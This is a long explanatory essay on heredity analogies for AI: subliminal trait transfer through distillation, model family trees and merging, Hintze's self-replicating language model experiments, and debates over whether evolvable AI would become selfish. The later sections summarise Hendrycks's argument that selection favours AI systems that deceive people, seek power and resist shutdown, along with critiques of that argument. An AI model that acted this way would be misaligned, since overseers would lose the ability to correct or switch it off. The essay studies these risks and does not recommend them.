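For example, take a network with two weights whose only output is their sum. The teacher's training raises the first weight by 3 and lowers the second by 1, so its output rises by 2. Training the student to match that output raises both of its weights equally, say by 2. The student's second weight moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's. But multiplying the two models' changes to each weight and adding the results gives an overall agreement of 3 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 4, the square of the rise in the teacher's output. If the preference for owls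 depends mainly on the first weight, the student acquires some of it through this training.

The same reasoning applies to any trait that the teacher learned by a gradient step on some loss L. Then Δ = −η∇L, where ∇L is the list of slopes of L, and the student's loss on the trait changes in proportion to

∇L · δ = −|JΔ|² / η

which is never positive. There is no such guarantee for a student with different starting weights. Its slopes differ from the teacher's, and most of the gap between their outputs has nothing to do with the trait.

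The theorem covers only the first small step of the student's training. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested later steps in a small network with ten outputs for the ten digits and three extra outputs that have no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to read handwritten digits. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It then read 55% of real digits correctly on average, although it had never trained on one.

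The student's training steps were only very slightly aligned with the direction that improves digit reading, with an average cosine of 0.0075. When the researchers removed this component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, the level of guessing, yet the student matched the three outputs as well as before. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why some of the alignment should survive many training steps.

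Starting from the same weights isn't enough for a student to pick up a teacher's trait, because the trait also has to affect the outputs that the student copies. In one of Zhang and Chen's experiments, teachers learned to confuse trousers with sandals, while students with the same starting weights copied only the teachers' responses to handwritten digits. In narrow, fully connected networks, the students made this mistake about 41% as often as their teachers did. In small convolutional networks, which process an image patch by patch, the students picked up almost none of the confusion.

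### What the student picks up

In language models, the teacher's system prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's activity. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the student learns a similar direction. When they removed the direction from the teacher's activity while it wrote its numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait. In Qwen, adding the directions for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not make the original model prefer those animals, and students did not acquire these preferences either.

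The directions for a trait are partly specific to each model. Adding Qwen's direction to Qwen made it better at predicting a Qwen teacher's numbers, while adding OLMo's direction to OLMo made it worse at predicting those numbers.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, asked whether the link between animals and numbers has any meaning. A teacher that likes cats might write more nines, for example, because people say cats have nine lives. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken meaningful links, but the shift in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. Accidental connections in the weights therefore seem to carry much of the signal, and two models are likely to share them only if they have a common origin.

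### Replications and disputes

Other researchers have reproduced the effect many times, but its strength varies. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral-8B. Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that preferred those animals. Training on chess moves also transferred preferences, though more weakly than training on numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transfer in eight further tasks. When the task was to write summaries, a preference for whales transferred almost every time and one for giraffes not at all. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), which used paraphrases of ordinary text, two of five preferences transferred strongly.

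Researchers disagree more sharply about the role of the fine-tuning method. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains an adapter that adds a few patterns to each weight matrix. The number of patterns is the adapter's rank. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer peaked at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

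The same researchers also found that the transfer of a trait depends heavily on the system prompt. They trained one student model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers with that prompt, 13% with no prompt and 0.9% with Qwen's usual prompt. The original model mentioned them in 8.9%.

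Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, corrected the claim about rank. The best learning rate depends on the rank, and once they tuned it separately for each rank, transfer fell steadily as rank rose. With 25,800 number sequences, a student with a rank-one adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trainable. Penalizing large changes and adding more data strengthened transfer at high ranks.

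So LoRA itself is not the cause. Feng and colleagues suggest that anything that pushes the student towards a simple change strengthens transfer. Adopting the teacher's preference is one simple change that fits all the numbers. A developer might have expected the opposite, since restricting how far a model can change is a common way to prevent side effects from fine-tuning.

### How far the resemblance to kinship goes

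Tang and colleagues measured how transfer depends on what two models have in common. They trained many students under different settings and counted those whose preference for the target animal was stronger than any control student's.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among these, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same finished model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
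| Pythia, different starting weights, text in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same finished model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different starting weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Traits can evidently pass between models that did not share starting weights. Transfer is strongest when both models come from the same finished model, and in OLMo, sharing training text helped at least as much as sharing a random start. Transfer between unrelated models is mostly small, and in Pythia the strongest cases came after long training that also made the student models worse at predicting text.

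Sharing a base model with the teacher gave the student no consistent advantage when the student was trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of its finished text. With this kind of training, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Some of this preference passed through the probabilities of animal words, which the student can learn from even if no such word appears in the text.

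With number sequences, transfer resembles kinship in that it is strongest between copies of one model and weaker between models that share only part of their history. But relatives are alike because they inherited the same genes, whereas subliminal learning passes on something that the common ancestor lacked. The teacher and student are more like siblings than parent and child, with one passing a newly acquired trait to the other. Their shared weights work like the decoder in Mitchell and Cheney's comparison, since the numbers have this effect mainly on a network close to the one that generated them. Bacteria are a closer parallel than families. Many can take up loose DNA, and they build it into their own genome more readily if its sequence is similar to theirs.

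Two siblings are also equally related to each other, but transfer between two models is often stronger in one direction. Pythia-160M passed the preference for bears to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion weights but acquired little from any of them. In the experiments with full probabilities, Pythia models could pass on a preference after 2,000 steps of pretraining but could not acquire one until about 4,000.

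### Family trees of two million models

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied descent on a much larger scale, using the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. People who upload a model can tag it with the name of the model it came from, and the researchers used these tags to build family trees. The tree of IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, has 147 members. The original has 18 children, of which 5 are fine-tuned versions and 13 store the same weights less precisely to save space. Only two of the 18 have children of their own. Some other trees are nearly 40 generations deep.

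The researchers treated each model's metadata, a short text listing details such as its licence, languages and task, as its DNA. They scored two models as similar if they shared many terms, giving rare terms more weight, and considered only links between fine-tuned models and their parents.

Models from one family were much more alike than models picked at random, and siblings were on average more alike than parent and child. Random mutation would produce the reverse. If each child changed 15% of its parent's traits at random, it would share 85% of them with its parent, but two siblings would share only about 0.85 × 0.85 = 72%, because a trait usually matches only if neither sibling has changed it. Siblings can be more alike than parent and child if they change in the same direction. For example, when a parent supports many languages and all its children list only English, the children match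 one another and differ from the parent.

Laufer and colleagues found several such one-way changes. A child had a different licence from its parent in about 15% of 320,065 cases, and 84% of these changes followed a single ordering of the 20 most common licences. Licences tended to change from commercial and restrictive ones, such as those of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, to permissive ones such as Apache 2.0, sometimes perhaps in breach of the parent's terms. Lists of languages became shorter and shifted towards English. The child's documentation was about half as long as the parent's.

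This is good evidence about what people do with models, but weaker evidence about heredity in the models. Changing a model's licence does not alter its weights. Around 30% of derived models have documentation labelled as automatically generated, so siblings may look alike because their makers used the same software. The trees also leave out unrecorded relationships.

### Inferring descent from behaviour

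Researchers have tried to infer the descent of models that lack a reliable record of it from how they behave. *PhyloLM* (2024) borrows a method that population geneticists use to compare populations by how common each allele, or variant of a gene, is in them. It treats the opening of a text as a gene and the possible next tokens as its alleles. The probability a model gives a token corresponds to the frequency of an allele in a population, so two models that continue many openings alike count as close relatives. The resulting distances between models also helped predict their scores on standard tests.

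*LLM DNA* (2025) also uses a standard method for drawing evolutionary trees to group models by differences in what they do. The method was given no release dates, but the tree broadly matched the order in which models appeared between 2023 and 2025, including the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3. The Qwen and Gemma families had longer branches than Llama, which suggests that their behaviour changed faster.

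Although both methods use genetic terms, they compare behaviour, which biologists would call a phenotype. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes without being closely related, and two models may likewise behave alike because they learned from similar text. Distillation makes this problem worse, since a student model can come to resemble its teacher without receiving any of its weights. A tree based on behaviour therefore can't show whether a likeness came from inherited weights, similar training text or distillation.

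### Merging two parents

Developers can also combine two models into one, most simply by averaging their weights:

θ(merged) = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

where λ sets the share of the first parent. Laufer and colleagues compare merging to sexual reproduction, but they left merged models out of their analysis of family likeness. Merges were much rarer than other kinds of descent, and a model with two parents does not fit into a tree. They expect that if merging becomes popular, nearly all the families on Hugging Face may join into a single network.

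Averaging the weights of unrelated models can go badly wrong. Suppose one network has a unit for fur followed by a unit for feathers, and its output is 3 times the first minus 3 times the second. Another network has the same two units in the opposite order, with output weights −3 and 3. The two networks behave identically. But in their average, each unit responds half to fur and half to feathers, and both output weights are zero, so the merged network gives the same output for every input.

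Models that come from the same parent mostly avoid this problem because their units still correspond, which is probably why Hoy and colleagues could blend their two versions of Qwen without a collapse in accuracy. Sexual reproduction similarly requires the parents' chromosomes to match closely enough to pair up.

Averaging differs from recombination in what it does to variation. A child receives each gene whole from one parent or the other, so a rare variant can return at full strength in a grandchild. Averaging dilutes it. If a weight varies between unrelated parents with variance V, the average of two parents has variance

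¼V + ¼V = ½V

and ten rounds of such mating would leave less than a thousandth of the original variation for selection to act on. Developers can avoid the dilution by adding up the parents' changes instead:

θ(merged) = θ₀ + (θ₁ − θ₀) + (θ₂ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the weights of the common ancestor. Each parent's changes then apply at full strength, although they may interfere with each other. The same arithmetic can strengthen or weaken a trait such as sycophancy in a single model.

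### Inheriting what a parent learned

The weights that change when a model learns are the same weights that people copy, so fine-tuning doesn't face the difficulty that Weismann saw in the case of the blacksmith's muscles. If a company trains a model to write better code, every later copy starts with that skill, whereas a child of two programmers still has to learn to program. The copies also start with any bad habits the model picked up in the same training.

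This contrast has exceptions on both sides. Animals can pass on some acquired changes, through methylation or by teaching their young. A model's descendants can lose what their ancestor knew if fine-tuning on one task damages other abilities, and they don't inherit what the ancestor picks up in a conversation.

Distillation can get around even this last limit. In most of the experiments on subliminal learning, the teacher's preference came from a few sentences in its system prompt, not from its weights, and deleting those sentences would have removed it. The student nevertheless acquired the preference as a change in its own weights or adapter, which anyone can then copy and fine-tune further. The teacher's weights didn't have to change first, whereas Weismann's blacksmith had to build his muscles before his children could supposedly inherit them.

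### Who copies and who chooses

People copy models, except in laboratory experiments where models copy themselves. A developer downloads a weight file, fine-tunes it and uploads the result. People also decide which models have descendants. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the drift towards English reflects demand for English-language products, and that the drift in licences reflects a preference for openness that outweighs the fear of legal trouble.

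In this population, the most useful models do not necessarily have the most children. The most downloaded model in the data detects explicit images, while the one with the most children, FLUX.1-dev, generates images.

A trait can also spread without anyone choosing it. A developer who picks a teacher model for its skill at mathematics may pass on a preference nobody has noticed, much as a helpful mutation in an asexual organism carries slightly harmful ones along with it. Checking the training data for references to the trait might not reveal it. Starting the student from a different base model would reduce the risk when the data are number sequences, but according to Tang and colleagues, it offers much less protection when the student learns from the teacher's full output probabilities.

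## An experiment with weights as the inherited material

The models on Hugging Face have descendants only because people copy them, so their family trees don't show whether weights could do everything a genome does. A genome directs the building of an organism that copies the genome, and it varies in ways that selection can use. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026), the artificial-life researcher Arend Hintze tested whether weights can do this too by comparing small language models that pass on a text with ones that pass on their weights.

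### Using a description twice

The experiments build on an idea of the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked in the late 1940s how a machine could build a copy of itself. A machine that contained a complete plan of itself would seem to need a plan of the plan as well, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this by using one description in two ways. Part A of the machine follows the description and builds whatever it describes. Part B copies the description without interpreting it. Part C makes A and B take turns, then attaches the copied description to the new machine. If φ(X) is the description of X, the whole system is

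(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

and it produces another system exactly like itself. The description doesn't have to describe itself, because B simply duplicates it. Cells likewise use DNA both to make proteins and as an original to duplicate when they divide.

Von Neumann also considered mutations. Suppose the description covers a further part, D, that does some other work. A random change in the description of A, B or C will usually produce offspring that can't reproduce, but a change in the description of D produces offspring that reproduce normally and pass on the altered D. Such a machine can evolve new abilities as long as most mutations affect D.

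*Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) applies the scheme to neural networks. A fixed network copies the weights of a second, stored network bit for bit. The fixed network plays the role of the laws of physics and is not itself copied. Neural networks can therefore copy weights perfectly, but selection requires differences between copies, and there are none if every copy is exact.

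### Two things to inherit

A language model normally can't read its own weights, and a program that copies its weight file would again make perfect copies. Hintze therefore tried two arrangements that produce some variation.

In one arrangement, the inherited material is a text that contains a computer program. Running the program creates a new language model and trains it on the same text, so the model learns to write the text out again. Each version the model writes can start an offspring, and the model's writing errors are the mutations. In the other arrangement, the offspring inherits the weights themselves. Running the model produces a text, and the program in that text copies the weights with a few random changes. An error in the text can affect how a model performs or how it makes its offspring, but the offspring doesn't inherit the text.

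| | Inherited text | Inherited weights |
|---|---|---|
| What develops from it | The weights, through training | The text, when the model runs |
| Source of mutations | The model's errors in writing the text | Random changes to weights during copying |
| Cost of each offspring | A training run | Copying a file |

Both arrangements use the inherited material twice, as von Neumann required. Both also depend on surrounding software that runs the programs and reads out the models' text. Hintze compares this software to the physics and chemistry around a cell. The software also kept the models off the internet.

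### Evolution with an inherited text

The first text consisted almost entirely of program code. Hintze followed one lineage for three generations and sampled 20 offspring in each. Of the 60 offspring, 43 were exact copies and the other 17 could not reproduce. Hintze then added a passage that the program ignores. A mutation in this passage did no harm. All 20 offspring of the model that carried it inherited the mutation, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those offspring.

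To see whether selection could improve copying, Hintze started a population of 100 models from a deliberately poor copier. Its text contained 48 short lines for settings such as the network's size, and damaging a line changed its setting slightly without breaking the program. At first, only about 5.5% of offspring were exact copies. Each model had the same amount of computation for training itself and producing offspring, and Hintze drew 100 of the offspring at random to form the next generation.

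After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies. Two mutations account for the improvement, one that made the network wider and one that made it learn faster. All 88 working models in the last generation had inherited both. Nobody scored the models on copying, but those that copied accurately left more working offspring.

Basing selection on working descendants mattered. In an earlier run, Hintze had instead favoured models that needed little computation to train. A mutant that hardly trained filled 99 of the 100 parent slots, its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

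Another lineage also carried a controller for a simple game, in which a player must catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The player has a blind spot and can't tell the blocks apart at a glance, so it has to remember what it has seen. The controller consisted of 64 letters, each specifying a move and a memory for one situation. At every step, Hintze's software scored the controllers of 20 offspring and continued the lineage from the best one that could reproduce. The score started at 47.5%. It passed 77.5%, the most a controller without memory can reach, within eight steps and reached 100% at step 107.

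This lineage varied its controller much more than the rest of its text. The program trained each model to give each of the controller's 64 letters about a 1 in 16 chance of changing, so an offspring typically differed from its parent in 4 of them. On average, 16 of 20 offspring matched their parent everywhere else. In von Neumann's terms, most mutations fell in D.

An ordinary program that mutated the 64 letters directly improved at about the same rate, so the language model did not make the search faster. Parts of the text that selection did not act on also deteriorated. An early mutation doubled the computation needed to make a copy, and a later one left the lineage unable to write three of the controller's twelve possible letters.

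### Evolution with inherited weights

For the second arrangement, Hintze used a network with 10,761 weights whose text contained a controller for the same game. It started with 40 of the 80 test trials correct. A model that could reproduce had a chance of becoming a parent in proportion to

1.2ᶜ

where c is the number of correct trials. A model with 48 correct trials, or 60%, would therefore leave 1.2⁸ ≈ 4.3 times as many offspring as the ancestor, so the reward for even a modest improvement was large.

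Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 models at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. At the highest rate, each weight had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, so a child had about 1.1 changed weights on average. At the lowest rate, about one child in 31 had any changed weights.

Average accuracy among the models that could still reproduce rose from 50% to only 57–60%, and no population came close to a perfect score. The share of models able to reproduce fell, and fell faster at higher mutation rates. At the highest rate, most of the populations died out, and 12 others stopped mutating.

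Hintze's explanation is that one blind mutation process altered both the copying machinery and the solution to the game. The code took up 1,430 of the text's 2,030 characters, so most mutations that changed the text at all changed the code. The pleiotropy of weights probably made this worse, since the network uses the same weight to predict many characters. If a mutation changed k characters at random positions, it would miss the code with probability

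(600/2,030)ᵏ

or about 30% for one character and 2.6% for three. Real changes are not spread so evenly, but a mutation that affects several characters is clearly more likely to break something. The controller also needed such mutations, because Hintze had written each of its 64 entries as a group of eight letters and counted the majority. This protected it from stray errors, but one changed letter could no longer improve it.

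The 12 populations that stopped mutating had all found the same solution. Two stray characters in the text disabled the instruction that changed the weights, and from then on every copy was exact. A simple calculation shows why such a model takes over. Suppose that a tenth of a mutating model's children can't reproduce. A model that never mutates then leaves 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 times as many working children, and after 50 generations its descendants have gained on the others by a factor of

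(1/0.9)⁵⁰ ≈ 194

A mutation that improves the controller would have to appear and spread before then. Hintze also tried preventing any child identical to its parent from reproducing, and all 80 populations died out.

These results don't show that text is a better genetic material than weights. Blind mutation of the first text was just as destructive, since all 17 mutants in that lineage failed to reproduce. The two experiments with the game also used different methods of mutation and selection. The text lineage had a mechanism that aimed mutations at the controller and continued from the best of 20 offspring at each step, while the populations with inherited weights drew parents partly by chance. The targeted mutations probably explain most of the difference in results, but Hintze did not test them with inherited weights.

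### Meltdown, drought and the mutation floor

In mutational meltdown, harmful mutations accumulate until a population goes extinct. Lansch-Justen, Cusseddu and colleagues (2022) studied how long this takes in *The extinction time under mutational meltdown driven by high mutation rates*, because doctors might drive a virus to extinction with drugs that raise its mutation rate. In a small population, chance can spread a harmful mutation that selection would remove from a large one. The mutation lowers fitness, which shrinks the population further and makes chance even more important.

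In *Extinction vortices are driven more by a shortage of beneficial mutations*, Mawass, Matheson and colleagues (2026) describe a second vicious circle, which they call mutational drought. A smaller population produces fewer helpful mutations, so it adapts more slowly and shrinks further. They calculated that a fall in numbers has 85% as much effect through drought as through meltdown for a population on the edge of survival in a stable environment. In a changing environment, drought usually matters more. Hintze's populations seem to have had both problems, since their models lost the ability to reproduce and hardly any mutation improved the controller. The software always refilled each population to 100, but fewer and fewer of them could reproduce.

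Unlike Hintze's 12 populations, populations of organisms keep mutating, even though most mutations that have any effect are harmful. As *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* recounts, the geneticist Alfred Sturtevant asked in 1937 why selection had not reduced the mutation rate to zero, and saw no possible answer. De Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues (2026), in *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type*, review two answers that biologists have since proposed. One is that once the rate is low, reducing it further brings so little benefit that chance outweighs selection. The other is that more accurate copying has drawbacks, such as the time and energy that proofreading takes. It is still unclear how well the first answer explains differences in mutation rate among mammals.

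Animals have about 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ mutations per DNA letter in each generation. Mawass and colleagues use a rate of 1.16 × 10⁻⁸ for humans, which gives a child about 70 new mutations across the roughly 6 billion letters in two sets of chromosomes. Hintze's models died out with about one changed weight per child. People can tolerate more changes because most mutations in human DNA don't affect fitness.

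Selection can lower an organism's mutation rate quickly when there is room for improvement. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* describes populations that lacked one of the main systems for repairing DNA and soon evolved lower rates by other means. But hundreds of genes affect how often DNA mutates, and no single change makes copying perfect. In Hintze's models, by contrast, one instruction caused all the inherited mutations, and computers need no extra resources to copy files exactly.

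Artificial replicators don't always stop mutating, either. Shvartzman and Ram (2024), in *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, evolved 1,000 networks for 6,000 generations. Each network learned to read handwritten digits and to copy its own genotype, a string of 100 ones and zeros that determined its architecture. It did not inherit weights. The mutation rate fell 175-fold, to about 0.04 mutations per copy. It probably stayed above zero because every network had to learn copying again, at the expense of learning to read digits. One mutation that moved part of a network from copying to digit reading raised accuracy on the digits from 93% to 96%, but reduced the share of offspring that worked from over 99% to 6%.

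Some bacteria have evolved a solution much like the one in Hintze's text lineage: contingency loci, stretches of DNA that mutate unusually often and help them cope with changing conditions, for instance inside a host. According to *Genomic and Global Approaches to Unravelling How Hypermutable Sequences Influence Bacterial Pathogenesis*, these loci can mutate up to once in 1,000 cell divisions, compared with about once in a billion for an average bacterial gene. *Selective and non-selective bottlenecks* credits Richard Moxon and colleagues with distinguishing contingency loci from genes for core functions such as replication, where mutation is constrained. Bacteria can thus produce many versions of a surface protein without risking their ability to divide.

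### When an outside program does the copying

Researchers had successfully evolved the weights of neural networks long before Hintze's experiments, in a field called neuroevolution. In *Deep Neuroevolution* (2017), Stanley, Clune and colleagues evolved networks with more than four million weights to play Atari video games and control a simulated walking body. A separate program copied the best networks, mutated the copies and scored them, so a mutation could make a network play badly but could not damage the copying program.

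Randomly changing thousands or millions of weights at once tends to destroy what a large network can already do. *Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients* (2017) reduced the damage by measuring how strongly each weight affects the outputs and making smaller changes to the most sensitive ones. Hintze's models had no such protection, since every weight was equally likely to change and the typical size of a change did not depend on how strongly the weight affected the text.

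Chang and Lipson (2018), in *Neural Network Quine*, trained a network to copy itself by outputting its own weights. They found that getting better at classifying images made the network worse at copying itself. Later generations of such networks lost the ability to classify images as copying errors built up.

Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues (2025), in *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves*, had more success by dividing the work. A program first makes an exact copy of the parent network. One part of the parent then generates random changes to add to the copy, and another part generates the weights of a small controller whose performance determines which networks reproduce. A little extra noise keeps the mutation rate above zero. In one task, the controller balanced a pole on a moving cart, and the researchers twice reversed the effect of its left and right commands. The population recovered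 perfect scores after both reversals in all ten runs. None of five other evolutionary methods did so consistently.

Weights can therefore serve as inherited material and help produce their own variation. Pedersen and colleagues' networks avoided the main problem in Hintze's experiment because mutations could not break the copying program. For the same reason, their experiment doesn't show that weights can also maintain the machinery that copies them.

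### Teaching a real language model's offspring

Hintze's evolving models learned little beyond their own text. To test whether a useful language model could reproduce through an inherited text, Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has 0.6 billion weights. The inherited text can't hold everything such a model has learned, so the child also had to learn from its parent. The child started with random weights and was trained by distillation to match the parent's probabilities for every next token in text the parent had generated.

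Hintze measured how much ability survived by

recovery = (child's accuracy − chance) / (parent's accuracy − chance)

averaged over seven standard tests. After training on 2 billion tokens, the child recovered about a third of its parent's margin over chance. On a test with four choices per question, for example, a parent that scored 70% would then have a child that scored about 40%. By contrast, the child copied the short inherited text almost perfectly.

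Part of the loss came from limited training, since the parent had learned from about 36 trillion tokens, 18,000 times as many as the child. Recovery might level off at about 41% however long the training lasts, but a straight upward line fits the results equally well. The child lost the most on text unlike what its parent usually writes. Hintze measured only one generation and expects further losses in each later one. If every generation kept a third of its parent's margin, great-grandchildren would have less than 4% of the original margin. Evolution would also need many children, and Hintze estimates that training 100 of them more thoroughly would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card.

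### How far the results reach

Inherited weights failed in an experiment that used tiny models and one basic design. Besides the four mutation rates, Hintze tried two mutation sizes, two network widths and two ways of writing the controller, but tested these only in single populations. Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model, wrote the original programs under Hintze's direction, and a different program might have been harder to break.

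Larger networks might also tolerate mutation better. The 4-billion-weight model that Hoy and colleagues trained with evolution strategies improved at its tasks even though random noise shifted nearly all its weights. A network with 10,761 weights has much less room for changes that have no effect. But nobody has tested whether a large model could keep a copying program intact through thousands of generations of such noise.

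Hintze leaves open whether a better design could succeed, and suggests copying the weights exactly and then fine-tuning each copy on a text that is passed down the lineage with variations. This design would also pass on acquired changes. A more direct test of weights as a genome would let models copy their own weights but direct most mutations at the weights that matter for the task. That would be difficult in an ordinary language model, where the same weights contribute to both copying and the task.

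## Whether heritable weights would make AI an agent

Hintze's small models evolved poorly when they inherited weights, but a better design may succeed. In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences that evolvable AI, meaning AI systems that can replicate, vary and undergo selection, may soon emerge. Szathmáry fears that these systems "will replace or at least dominate humans", according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

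Evolving AI systems would not have to be very intelligent to do harm. The rabies virus has no mind, yet it changes the behaviour of the mammals it infects in ways that help it spread. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry therefore think that the ability to keep evolving greater complexity may be a more important milestone than human-level intelligence. Their warning combines the claim that AI can evolve with a claim about agency, that evolved AI will look after itself in ways that harm us.

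### Breeders and ecosystems

The PNAS paper describes two ways AI might evolve. In the breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which variants reproduce. This already happens. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* lists some of the paper's examples, including Promptbreeder, which varies the instructions for a language model and keeps the ones that work best. Another example, AutoML-Zero, started from basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered central ideas of machine learning.

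In the ecosystem scenario, nobody scores the variants. They persist if they spread, whether by being useful, taking resources from others or evading removal. More than 30 years ago, Tom Ray built a small world of this kind, called Tierra, in which self-copying programs competed for memory and processor time. They evolved strategies that Ray had not written. Parasites saved resources by leaving out the copying steps and using those of neighbouring programs. The hosts then evolved resistance, and new parasites evolved that exploited the old ones.

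Müller and colleagues think that some current research is "edging closer" to an ecosystem. They point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a changed version of it, and tests the result. The philosopher Maarten Boudry disagrees in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* An agent's chance of having offspring depends mostly on its scores on two sets of programming tasks that people chose. Boudry seems right about this case, since a population selected by test scores is being bred, even if a computer program does the scoring.

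The example also has little to do with weights. The Darwin Gödel Machine passes on the agents' program code, and Promptbreeder passes on text. As Hintze notes, the language model in such systems generates the mutations and does not itself reproduce. Other parts of the PNAS paper are closer to the DNA comparison. The paper discusses adapters, merged models and inherited weights as ways to preserve and recombine useful changes. Its abstract, which The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* reprints in part, proposes to "treat model variants as genetic material" when regulating them.

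Müller and colleagues also expect AI to evolve much faster than organisms, because it can pass on what it learns and doesn't have to wait for lucky mutations. Bacteria can pick up a resistance gene that another lineage has already evolved. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* reports that Müller and colleagues suggest a language model could similarly predict what it needs to replicate and survive, then find code that provides it. But a model that did this would already be acting on a goal of replicating. Evolution could not fully explain its agency, because that agency would be part of the explanation for how it evolves.

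The paper also acknowledges that people still supply the power, hardware and repairs that AI systems need, and that the policies of the companies that deploy AI limit how freely it can evolve. It rates the breeder scenario as less likely to end in catastrophe than the ecosystem scenario.

### From copying to self-preservation

The inference from heredity to agency has five steps.

1. A model's weights carry information that shapes its behaviour.
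2. People, or the models themselves, copy the weights with variations.
3. Some variants spread more than others because of how they behave.
4. Behaviour that helps a model to spread therefore becomes more common.
5. Protecting and promoting itself helps a model to spread, so AI will come to do both.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had made a broader version of this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. One of them, that later versions resemble earlier ones, can be met without copying weights, because developers who train a model from scratch still reuse the architecture, data and training methods of successful models. Hendrycks's argument therefore doesn't depend on weights being like DNA.

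To illustrate the last step, Hendrycks compares an AI system that is easy to switch off with one that a company relies on so heavily that switching it off would disrupt its daily work. The company is more likely to keep the second. Similarly, an AI told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it may bring in more profit and lead more companies to copy it. Competition would also push companies to check their AI systems less and give them more open-ended tasks. Hendrycks expects that, over many generations, the most influential systems will come to deceive people, seek power and resist being shut down.

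Hendrycks calls this selfishness, but defines it as behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends to. A liver fluke is selfish in this sense when it makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both. An AI that does a job well enough to put a person out of work is selfish in the same sense. Hendrycks later warns that an intelligent system that intends to be selfish could anticipate our countermeasures. This is a much stronger claim, because a system can spread at our expense without anticipating anything.

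Hendrycks supports the use of evolutionary theory outside biology with the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

change in average z = [Cov(w, z) + E(w · d)] / w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of successors an individual leaves, and w̄ is its average. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. The last term is the population average of w · d, where d is how much an individual's successors differ from it in the trait.

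Suppose that half of all AI assistants are hard to switch off (z = 1) and the other half are easy (z = 0). The hard ones leave 1.1 successors on average and the easy ones 0.9. The covariance is then 0.05, and if successors are just like their predecessors, the share that is hard to switch off rises from 50% to 55%. Now suppose that developers notice the problem and retrain a fifth of the successors of the hard ones to be easy. The last term becomes

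½ × 1.1 × (−0.2) = −0.11

and the share falls to 44% instead. Selection still favours the assistants that are hard to switch off, but correction outweighs it. Meeting Lewontin's conditions therefore doesn't settle which way a trait will go.

The equation also works for traits unrelated to goals. The compressed versions of IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, are in its family tree because they are small, but being small doesn't make a model steer towards spreading. The fifth step therefore needs evidence that self-protective behaviour is the kind that spreads, and that something in the model directs this behaviour as circumstances change.

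### What domestication changes

Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich reject the fifth step. In *The Selfish Machine?*, they agree that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but object that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of "natural selection". The minimal sense includes a farmer choosing which bull to breed. Hendrycks shows that AI meets this definition, then predicts that AI will be selfish based on what happens in the wild, where nobody chooses which animals breed. Dog breeders, by contrast, often killed dogs that were aggressive towards people.

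Boudry and Friederich also doubt that AI is a typical case of evolution. They use Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which populations can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. Typical natural selection works with small, undirected changes that pass from parents to offspring, but AI developers borrow ideas from competitors, redesign whole systems at once and have some idea of what a change will do. Above all, they choose which versions to keep. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction.

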